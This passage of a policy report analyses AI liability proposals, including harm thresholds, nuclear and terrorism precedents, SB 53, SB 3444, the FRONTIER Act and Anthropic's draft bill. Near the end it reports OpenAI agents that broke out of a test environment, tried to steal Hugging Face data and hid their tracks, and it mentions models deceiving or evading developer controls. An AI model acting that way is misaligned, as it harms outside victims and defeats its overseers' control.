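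Weil concedes two other weaknesses. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability handles a catastrophic risk poorly if no smaller accident is likely to come first. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also agrees that developers might work hard to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the underlying danger. For example, a developer could train a model not to deceive patients in clinical trials, yet the model might still deceive people elsewhere. Weil's answer is to give the elasticity term a lot of weight, but juries would then have to estimate that term accurately, and it is the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

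Some risks would also be too large for a firm to pay for under this proposal. Weil's own example is a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, and valuing each life at $13.7 million as US regulators do, the expected loss is about $110 billion. The $20 billion firm could not pay that either, and it would be judgment-proof again for any extinction risk above about one in 5.5 million. The firm would still have a stronger incentive to be careful than it has now, because it could lose everything in a fairly ordinary accident, but that incentive would not keep growing for the largest risks.

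Besides punitive damages, Weil's framework includes strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a notice for a talk at Harvard College (2026). Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators set proper rules. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replies that liability deals directly with the central problem, which is that developers create risks for other people.

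Trout instead proposes that the government charge developers in advance. Each developer above a compute threshold would pay a fee for every large training run, based on the run's risk. Experts and developers would estimate that risk in a survey that rewards answers that prove more common than the other participants predicted, which in theory encourages honesty. The fees would help pay for safety research. Because developers would pay before any accident, nobody would have to show that a loss had reached a certain size. But the scheme depends on the survey producing good estimates of events that have never happened, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He also notes that neither a government nor a company could pay for an existential catastrophe.

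### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear plants without protection from unlimited claims and insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the industry's liability and guaranteed a pool of money for victims. Each large plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The private insurance requirement is close to what this report's theory of deterrence would suggest, because it is based on how much coverage insurers are willing to provide.

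The act has a separate harm threshold, which Congress added in 1966. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the companies involved can no longer argue that they took reasonable care or that the victim was careless, and they cannot rely on governmental or charitable immunity. They also cannot use a shorter state time limit against people who sue within three years of discovering their injury and its cause. Victims still have to prove that the accident caused their injuries.

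The NRC's regulations require an accident to pass two tests. The first concerns radiation outside the plant. It is met if someone there could have received a dose of more than 20 rem to the whole body, with other limits for particular organs and for contaminated land. The second concerns damage, and an accident can pass it in any of these ways:

- Five or more people outside the plant die or go to hospital within 30 days, with clinical signs of injury from the release.
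- One person suffers at least $2.5 million in damage, or everyone together suffers at least $5 million.
- At least 50 people each suffer $5,000 or more in damage, and the total is at least $1 million.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It was the worst accident at a commercial nuclear plant in US history, and about 140,000 people left the area. In April 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC estimated that the highest dose anyone outside the plant could have received was less than 0.1 rem, under 1/200 of the whole-body limit.

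The dollar test was probably not the obstacle. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including payments to families who had fled their homes. They could pay this because the insurance also covered ordinary nuclear incidents. The finding affected only the companies' defences, so people who sued had to answer arguments about fault that the companies would otherwise have been barred from making.

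*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar category for AI, the "Critical AI Occurrence". Only developers would be liable for these events, and they would be strictly liable up to a cap set by law. Trout responds to the concern that a cap would encourage carelessness by arguing that bankruptcy already caps what a company pays, and that a legal cap at least makes the risk insurable. This argument is persuasive if the cap is close to what the developer can actually pay, but a much lower cap would make the judgment-proof problem worse.

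Three Mile Island shows a risk in copying this idea. The public and the industry treated the accident as a turning point, but it fell far below a threshold that experts had written specifically for nuclear power. The threshold's dollar amount was modest, too. Its $5 million figure from the 1960s is less than $50 million in today's money, compared with the $1 billion in SB 53.

### The terrorism precedent

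After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism coverage and commits the federal government to sharing very large losses. The Act applies two harm thresholds, one after the other.

The first threshold governs certification. The Treasury secretary, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, decides whether an event meets the law's definition of an act of terrorism. The act must have been dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, caused damage in the United States (with a few exceptions for places such as US aircraft and embassies), and been part of an effort to coerce the public or influence the government. The secretary cannot certify it unless property and casualty insurance losses exceed $5 million.

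Under the 2019 renewal of the law, the government pays only if the insurance industry's losses from certified acts exceed a second threshold of $200 million in a year. Even then, each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance. The government pays 80% of the rest, up to a yearly limit of $100 billion for the whole programme, and must later recover some of the money through charges on policyholders.

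A threshold in dollars of insured loss can miss an attack that mainly injures people. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260. President Barack Obama called it an act of terrorism, but the Treasury never certified it as one. Insured losses that count under the law apparently did not reach $5 million, partly because health insurance, which paid for much of the victims' treatment, does not count. The bombing might well have passed SB 53's casualty threshold, depending on how many of the injuries were serious.

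The Treasury did not announce a decision. This left some businesses unsure of their cover, because many policies treat certified and uncertified attacks differently. In 2015 Congress ordered the Treasury to study the process and set a timetable for future decisions.

Under both precedents, one official body decides whether an event has crossed the threshold, and courts cannot review that decision. This prevents years of litigation over the exact size of the loss, although it gives officials a lot of power. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a court would have to settle any dispute over a developer's judgment.

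### Did anyone explain the AI figures?

California's legislative committees publish an analysis of each bill before they vote on it. Four analyses of SB 1047 and SB 53 discuss the harm thresholds, but none explains why those particular figures were chosen.

In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis of SB 1047, Senator Wiener explained the compute threshold by saying that nobody had yet trained such a large model and nobody could rule out dangerous abilities without testing. The analysis contains no such explanation for the $500 million damage threshold. It does record that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but called the figure "remarkably high" and very hard to assess in early testing. The institute wanted legislators to remove the figure for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, so that a developer would have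 to deal with a model's ability to attack a power grid however much damage was likely. Legislators kept the $500 million, though by June they had added mass casualties as an alternative.

In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* discussed at length whether 10^26 operations was too many or too few and proposed a way to update the number, but it repeated the $500 million figure without comment.

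By July 2025, SB 53 set its threshold at more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) comes closest to giving a reason, describing this as a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations". That explains why the figures are high, but not why they are 100 casualties and $1 billion rather than, say, 80 casualties and $2 billion.

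By September, legislators had lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen changes made to satisfy opponents, including a higher revenue threshold and a lower maximum penalty. The lower casualty figure is not on the list, which makes sense because it widened the law. In the same period, legislators narrowed the law by replacing "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" with "single incident". They may have traded one change for the other, but the committee does not mention a trade.

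Legislators most likely wanted numbers that sounded catastrophic and were easy to remember. This isn't necessarily a bad way to choose. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is also a round number, and having a limit matters more than the exact figure. But lawmakers have decades of crash data on speed limits and can see what happens when they change one.

### Comparing lives with dollars

The value of a statistical life can be used to check whether the casualty and damage thresholds describe losses of similar size. It is the dollar value US agencies put on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They base it on how much people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death.

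The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at $13.7 million for 2024. That value rises with prices and incomes. If it grew 3.5% a year, it would be about $14.7 million in 2026. The department values preventing a serious injury, which is in the middle of its injury scale, at 10.5% of the value for a death.

| Casualties | Value at $13.7 million per death | Value at $14.7 million per death |
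|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | $685 million | $735 million |
| 100 deaths | $1.37 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 50 serious injuries | $72 million | $77 million |

The thresholds are fairly consistent in how they weigh deaths against damage. The original RAISE Act treated 100 deaths like $1 billion in damage, which implies $10 million per death. SB 53 treats about 50 deaths like $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death. The official value per death lies between these figures and would make $1 billion equal to 68 to 73 deaths. Legislators could have made SB 53's death and damage thresholds match at the official value by lowering the damage figure to about $700 million.

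Injuries are different because SB 53 counts them together with deaths. By the department's method, 51 serious injuries would be valued at about $75 million, yet they would pass the threshold, while $900 million of property damage would not. In dollar terms, the threshold for serious injuries is therefore less than a tenth of the threshold for property damage.

That may be deliberate. Many people think the law should protect people more than property, and property is easier to insure. The comparison is also imperfect, because the official value measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, not how bad it is for 50 people to die at once, which can frighten a whole country. It still shows that the damage threshold is the more demanding of the two, and that critics who call SB 53's threshold too high have a better case about money than about casualties.

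### Inflation

SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation. If inflation runs at 2.5% a year, $1 billion will buy in ten years what $781 million buys today, and at 3% it will buy what $744 million buys today.

SB 1047 would have indexed its $500 million figure to inflation, which at 2.5% a year would have raised it to about $640 million after ten years. California's SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws don't index their figures. If the value of a statistical life keeps growing at 3.5% a year, 50 deaths will be valued at $1 billion by about 2035, so inflation will slowly close the gap between SB 53's thresholds for deaths and for damage.

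The effect of ten years of inflation on a fixed threshold is small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of catastrophic damage. Over longer periods, inflation can change what a law covers, as it has with the $5 million threshold in the nuclear regulations. In terrorism insurance, Congress has instead raised the payment threshold several times when renewing the programme, from $5 million to $200 million. Automatic indexing would adjust the figure without new legislation, but regular renewal makes lawmakers reconsider it.

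### Losses just above and below the line

Suppose a law applies to events that cause at least $1 billion in damage. One accident causes $999 million and another causes $1.001 billion. The difference is $2 million, or 0.2%, but the two developers may face completely different rules, which is known as a cliff effect.

The law professor Adam Kolber discusses this pattern in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). In a smooth law, a small change in the facts produces a small change in the legal result, such as a slightly longer sentence for a thief who steals slightly more. In a bumpy law, a small change in the facts can change the result greatly, while a much larger change elsewhere may make no difference. Kolber argues that lawmakers often use bumpy rules without a good reason, even though the things they care about, like harm and blame, usually vary by degrees.

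A sharp damage threshold gives people strong reasons to fight over the measurement. Experts valuing the damage from a large cyberattack could easily disagree by 10%, so an incident near the threshold could end up on either side of it. The developer will argue for a low total if crossing the threshold brings extra duties, and for a high one if it brings a liability shield, as in SB 3444.

The terrorism programme can produce the odd result that an insurer pays less for a more damaging attack. Suppose only one insurer is affected, and it has to bear the first $100 million of its losses. If a certified attack costs it $190 million, the $200 million threshold is not met and it pays everything. If the attack costs it $210 million, the government pays 80% of the $110 million above the insurer's share, or $88 million. The insurer pays the remaining $122 million, which is $68 million less than it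 would pay for the smaller attack.

Lawmakers can avoid a sharp cutoff by phasing in a penalty as damage rises. If the penalty rose steadily from nothing at $500 million in damage to its full amount at $1.5 billion, an accident of $999 million would bring 49.9% of the penalty and one of $1.001 billion would bring 50.1%. Experts would still disagree about the damage, but a small disagreement would change the penalty only slightly. Lawmakers could also use several steps, with light duties after moderate harm and heavier ones after worse harm. Each jump would be smaller, although there would be more of them. Trout's risk-based fee would be smoother still, because it would have no harm threshold.

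Rules whose consequences increase gradually with the size of the loss also have drawbacks. A single number is easier to remember, and officials can apply it without calculating a different result for every case. Some consequences also can't be divided. A developer can pay half a penalty, but it either has to file an incident report or doesn't, just as a court either allows a defence or doesn't. A sharp cutoff is unavoidable in those cases, and the best lawmakers can do is make someone trustworthy responsible for deciding which side of it an event falls on.

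### Why the cliff is gentler for a risk

A sharp cutoff matters much less when the figure describes a risk that a developer has to manage, as it mostly does in SB 53. A developer that studies how terrorists might use its model to release a pathogen might estimate anything from five deaths to 50,000, depending on the pathogen, the weather and how quickly doctors responded. The danger would belong in the safety plan whether the threshold was 50 deaths or 100, and the precautions would be the same.

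Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences. It adds a subject to a plan the developer must write anyway, and no victim gains or loses a claim because of it. So nobody has much reason to spend millions of dollars proving that a possible attack would kill 48 people rather than 52.

The Future of Life Institute is right, in its complaint about SB 1047, that a developer cannot test whether a cyberattack would cost $400 million or $600 million. A sensible developer would plan for the attack in either case. A less careful one could use the uncertainty as an excuse to leave it out, and officials would find it hard to prove the estimate wrong. A risk threshold avoids arguments about exact totals by giving developers more discretion.

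The figure can still matter for accidents that can only do a limited amount of harm. If a model controls machinery at a site where only 40 people work and nobody lives nearby, the casualty threshold of 50 excludes that danger, however likely it is, unless the property damage could exceed $1 billion. Small differences in estimated risk can also matter a great deal when crossing the threshold has severe consequences, as in Anthropic's draft federal bill. A company whose model the government wanted to block would have a strong reason to dispute whether 45 or 55 people were at risk.

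## What follows when the line is crossed: duties, penalties, immunity and emergency powers

Most of the AI laws and bills define a catastrophe in nearly the same way but attach very different consequences to it. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent one. SB 53 only requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing one. SB 3444 would excuse some careless developers from paying for one, and the FRONTIER Act would allow a federal official to suspend a model that seemed about to cause one.

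### SB 1047 and the $500 million misreading

Under SB 1047, a developer could have faced penalties after a loss much smaller than $500 million, and could have contributed to a larger loss without breaking the bill's rules. People often summarised the bill inaccurately, as making developers liable only after their models had caused $500 million in damage.

In the California Legislature's final text, the $500 million figure appears only in the definition of a critical harm, the kind of event developers would have had to guard against. Their duties would have applied even to models that had never hurt anyone. Before training a large model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent one.

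The penalties had separate conditions, none of which required a minimum loss. The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property, led to a theft or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the limits would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to comply, even if the violation had harmed nobody.

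For example, a developer might have ignored SB 1047's security requirements, allowing thieves to copy its model and use it to destroy $3 million of hospital equipment. That loss is far below $500 million, but the attorney general could still have sought a penalty. The hospital could also have sued for negligence, because the bill left people's rights under other laws in place.

Even after a loss above $500 million, a developer would have been liable only if the attorney general showed a violation, which for the most important duties meant showing a lack of reasonable care. Under the bill, courts were to consider the quality of the safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A developer that did well on all four would have had a good defence.

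The figure did limit the bill in one way, by narrowing which harms developers had to prevent. For example, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models did not apply to a danger that could cause at most $50 million in damage and no mass casualties. The figure did not set a minimum loss that a victim had to suffer before the state could act.

### Plans, audits and fines

SB 53 imposes no general duty to take reasonable care. The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own safety plan. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is and is capped at $1 million per violation.

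Penalties under SB 53 therefore do not depend on reaching the harm threshold. A developer can owe one even when nobody has been hurt. A developer whose model contributed to 60 deaths can owe none if it wrote an adequate plan, followed it and reported the deaths.

New York's original RAISE Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The 2026 amendment lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 relies on civil penalties too, but it also requires developers to hire independent auditors, which makes it harder for them to publish a good plan and then ignore it.

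These sums are small for the companies involved. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin. A developer that cared only about money would not spend $50 million on a precaution to avoid one such penalty. But a published plan could matter in an ordinary lawsuit. If a developer promised to test its models for help with bioweapons and then skipped the tests, a victim's lawyer could use the broken promise as evidence of negligence, and the damages might be far larger than the penalty.

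The federal FRONTIER Act has a tougher version of this approach. It would require the largest developers to undergo regular assessments by an independent verification organisation, a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer that broke the assessment rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a month of noncompliance could lead to $30 million in penalties.

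### Immunity for the largest harms

SB 3444 would use the harm threshold to protect developers. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer would also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

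The shield would cover negligence but not recklessness. A negligent developer might miss a danger that a competent one would notice, while a reckless developer knows about a serious danger and ignores it. The difference often depends on what managers knew, which is hard for a victim to prove.

Under SB 3444, a developer could be better off if its mistake did more damage. If a developer carelessly released an AI agent that broke into bank accounts with no human intervention and stole $10 million, the banks could sue for negligence and recover their losses. If the same agent stole $2 billion, the theft would pass the $1 billion threshold, and the developer would owe nothing, provided it had published the two documents and had not been reckless.

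The shield could also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Consider a company worth $20 billion that finds two flaws in its agent, each of which would cost $5 million to fix:

| | Chance of a loss | Size of the loss | Expected harm | Expected liability without the shield | Expected liability with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
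| Flaw B | 1% | $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $0 |

Without the shield, the company would save money by fixing both flaws. The shield means that fixing flaw B, which has five times the expected harm of the other flaw, would save the company nothing in damages. But a company that knew about flaw B and didn't fix it might count as reckless and lose the shield, so the bill would most weaken the incentive to look for such flaws.

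A liability shield that starts at $1 billion removes liability where it would still have worked, because the largest AI companies could pay for a $2 billion disaster. One argument for a shield is that liability works poorly when losses are too large for the developer to pay, which is reasonable for a $100 billion disaster. SB 3444 would also leave the victims of a negligent developer without a fund comparable to the guaranteed pool of money that came with the nuclear industry's limit on liability.

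OpenAI supported the bill, arguing that its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced models while letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that a transparency law should keep developers accountable instead of giving them broad protection from liability. OpenAI's concern about a patchwork is a good reason for states to ask for the same documents, but a weak reason for immunity, since California, New York and Illinois now have similar disclosure rules without granting immunity.

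Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026. It went to a Senate panel on AI and social media, and in late March the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline to 24 April. Illinois lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which preserves existing rights to sue.

The FRONTIER Act includes a narrower immunity that has attracted less attention and would protect licensed evaluators, not developers. Nobody could sue an evaluator over losses from a catastrophic risk that came true, except for death or serious physical injury caused by the evaluator's willful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

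Perhaps few evaluators would accept the work without some protection, because one missed danger could bankrupt them. But the exception to the immunity does not cover property losses. Victims could not sue an evaluator who deliberately approved an unsafe agent that then stole $2 billion, but they might be able to sue if it stole $10 million, because the immunity applies only to catastrophic losses.

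### Strict liability above the same line

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that criticised SB 1047's $500 million figure, has proposed nearly the opposite of SB 3444. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims could sue the developer directly, without having to prove that it was careless or that the model was defective.

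The institute's threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Harms within any 12-month period could count together, so 100 separate deaths in a year could qualify. A developer that released its model's weights would also be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by modified versions for the next five years.

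This bill would still have a cliff effect. Victims of a $1 billion accident would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but victims of a $999 million accident would, which can be very difficult when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Victims of smaller accidents would not lose any rights, however, because the bill would leave negligence and product liability claims in place. The threshold would make it easier to sue over the largest losses, whereas SB 3444 would make it much harder.

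### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. The secretary could stop the developer from training the model, releasing it or using it internally. A narrower order could, for example, block only certain users or require extra safeguards.

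The process has two stages. The secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment that the risk exists. The secretary would normally warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days.

To keep the restriction in place, the secretary would then have to make a full written finding, with facts and reasons, and issue a final order. A final order would last up to 90 days. The secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

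If the secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the developer would have until 11 March to ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department. The department would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. A final order issued that day would last until 9 July.

During the first stage, a court could review the order only if the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but would have to show that the order was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

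Breaking an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting 45 days could cost up to $450 million. Anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through section 8. This would protect developers from improvised bans, although officials could still act on other legal grounds.

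A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give a similar power to a different department. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). A Politico report republished by Lieu's office describes penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum.

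### Anthropic's draft

Stanciuc explains that under Anthropic's October 2026 draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model and would have to prove the imminent risk to that court.

The draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act but seems to cover fewer causes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) lists a biological weapon, a cyberattack and a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some serious crimes by unsupervised models. If this description of the draft is right, the government could not use Anthropic's procedure to block a model that was helping someone make nerve gas.

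The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, according to Hashim. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge could presumably still consider that harm, but listing only the harms of blocking might influence the decision.

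Critics also dislike the rules for evaluators in Anthropic's draft, which would only require them to register. Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators need a government licence and the government sets standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators under the draft to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits, since developers would choose and pay them. The draft prohibits payments that depend on the result, but an evaluator could still worry about losing the next contract if its report is harsh.

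Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argues that federal rules replacing state laws should at least be able to change over time. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to make the rules stricter.

The strongest reason for involving a court is that officials can misuse a power to stop a company's main product. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same department would issue the provisional order, hold the hearing and decide whether its own evidence was good enough. A government that disliked a developer could keep its model offline for more than a month before a judge considered the evidence. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after an unpredictable administration had targeted it, but the concern is reasonable whatever Anthropic's motive.

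Under the draft, the public bears the burden of delay. Federal judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but they would need to understand a technical dispute well enough to decide it without relying on the department's judgment. If a model is already helping people make a pathogen, a week could be too long. Congress could instead let a suspension start immediately and end after a few days unless a court confirmed it. That would keep most of the FRONTIER Act's speed while giving the developer an independent hearing much sooner.

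Anthropic initially defended the draft. According to Bot Mutiny, a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies" that the company had been promoting since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some other complaints. Hashim himself says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

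### What a higher figure would do

A lower harm threshold makes a law stricter when crossing it triggers a duty or a power to stop a model, but more lenient when crossing it triggers an immunity.

| Law or bill | Consequence of crossing the threshold | Effect of raising the figure |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Developer must take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Weaker duty, because it covers fewer dangers |
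| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended and SB 315 | Large developer must address the risk in its plan | Weaker duty, because the plan can leave out more dangers |
| SB 3444 | Developer can avoid liability | Narrower immunity, so more victims can sue |
| FRONTIER Act, evaluators | Evaluator is immune from most lawsuits | Narrower immunity, so more victims can sue |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8, and Anthropic's draft | Government can block or restrict a model | Weaker power, because fewer dangers justify using it |
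| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Victims can recover without proving fault | Fewer victims benefit |

A developer wanting to reduce its obligations would therefore ask for a high threshold in SB 53 and a low one in SB 3444. Lawmakers who copy a definition from one bill to another need to check what it does in the new bill.

The FRONTIER Act uses one definition of catastrophic risk for several purposes, so changing the damage figure in that definition would affect all of them. Lowering it from $1 billion to $500 million would make developers plan for more dangers and let the secretary stop more models. It would also give evaluators immunity for more accidents and widen preemption, since the state laws the bill would displace are largely those concerning catastrophic risks. Congress could avoid these side effects by setting a separate figure for each purpose.

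### Ordinary liability below the threshold

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 leave other law in place, so people can still sue over harms of any size. A small business that loses $20,000 because of a faulty AI agent can sue without showing that anyone else lost money. It still needs a suitable legal claim, such as negligence, breach of contract or product liability (which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products).

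US courts are still working out whether AI software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over a chatbot that she said had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. The court allowed her product liability claim to proceed and found that the app could count as a product, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. At that early stage, the court had not decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

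The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would classify AI systems as products. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, it would let people bring federal product liability claims when an AI system causes harm. A Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act, would require developers and companies that use AI to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Both proposals address harm in general rather than catastrophes specifically.

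The European Union has gone further by removing a minimum loss that was already very low. Under its 1985 Product Liability Directive, people could claim for property damage only if it exceeded €500, a rule meant to keep trivial cases out of court. Countries applied it differently. Germany deducted the €500 from each claim, so someone with €600 of damage could recover €100. In Britain, which set its own minimum of £275, a person whose loss exceeded that amount could recover all of it, which created a small cliff effect that the German method avoided.

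The new directive sets no minimum amount of damage for a claim, and it no longer lets countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so AI systems are covered. People can claim for medically recognised psychological harm and for destroyed or corrupted data, unless they used the data for professional purposes.

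Claimants in the EU still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect or a causal link in some difficult cases. The directive would do little for a company whose business stopped during an outage, because it covers individuals and excludes pure economic loss. It removes a legal barrier for someone with €300 of damage, but that person still faces the cost of going to court.

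### What federal law would displace

The June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's preemption section has no end date, but it covers only disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers in these areas.

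Those subjects cover most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so critics and supporters agree that the bill would displace them. The bill would leave in place general laws that do not target AI developers, so ordinary negligence claims would survive. States could also keep child-protection laws and most rules for businesses that use AI.

It is less clear whether the federal bill would block a new state law like SB 1047. The federal wording covers disclosure, auditing and reporting, so it may leave room for a state duty to take reasonable care, and for the strict liability that the Future of Life Institute wants. Developers would probably argue that such laws interfere with the federal system even if section 9 does not mention them, and a court would have to decide.

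Anthropic's draft would go further than the FRONTIER Act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's rule that only section 8 can be used to stop a model applies to federal officials, not to states. Calvin argues that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. This part of the criticism is persuasive, because the draft would replace a possible route through the state courts with one that only the Commerce Department could use.

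SB 3444's liability shield would have ended if the federal government had adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would probably have met that condition, so the two could not have operated together for long.

### Liability for rogue agents

Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had hacked outside systems. In one incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data from the AI company Hugging Face and attempted to cover their tracks (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An incident like this can be serious even if it causes far less than $1 billion in damage, so a rule that applies only to catastrophes would do little for the victims.

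*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules, but that experts doubt existing US law covers agents that act on their own. The main difficulty in criminal law is intent. Prosecutors in a hacking case usually have to prove that a person meant to break in, and there may be no such person if an agent chose the target by itself. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he thought state negligence law and federal consumer protection law could already support some civil cases, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

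Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

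The bill's "should have known" standard is close to negligence, which is normal in a civil lawsuit but unusual for a serious crime, so the criminal part of the bill is likely to face more opposition. Because almost every advanced agent can now do some hacking, most cases against developers would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

In early October, Representative Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act. The bill would make it easier for third parties, such as a company attacked by an AI agent, to sue the agent's developer, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

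Neither of the two liability proposals appears to add a damage threshold like the one in SB 53, and their sponsors have not presented them as laws only for catastrophes. At the hearing, Hawley gave the examples of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room and one that shuts down a bank.

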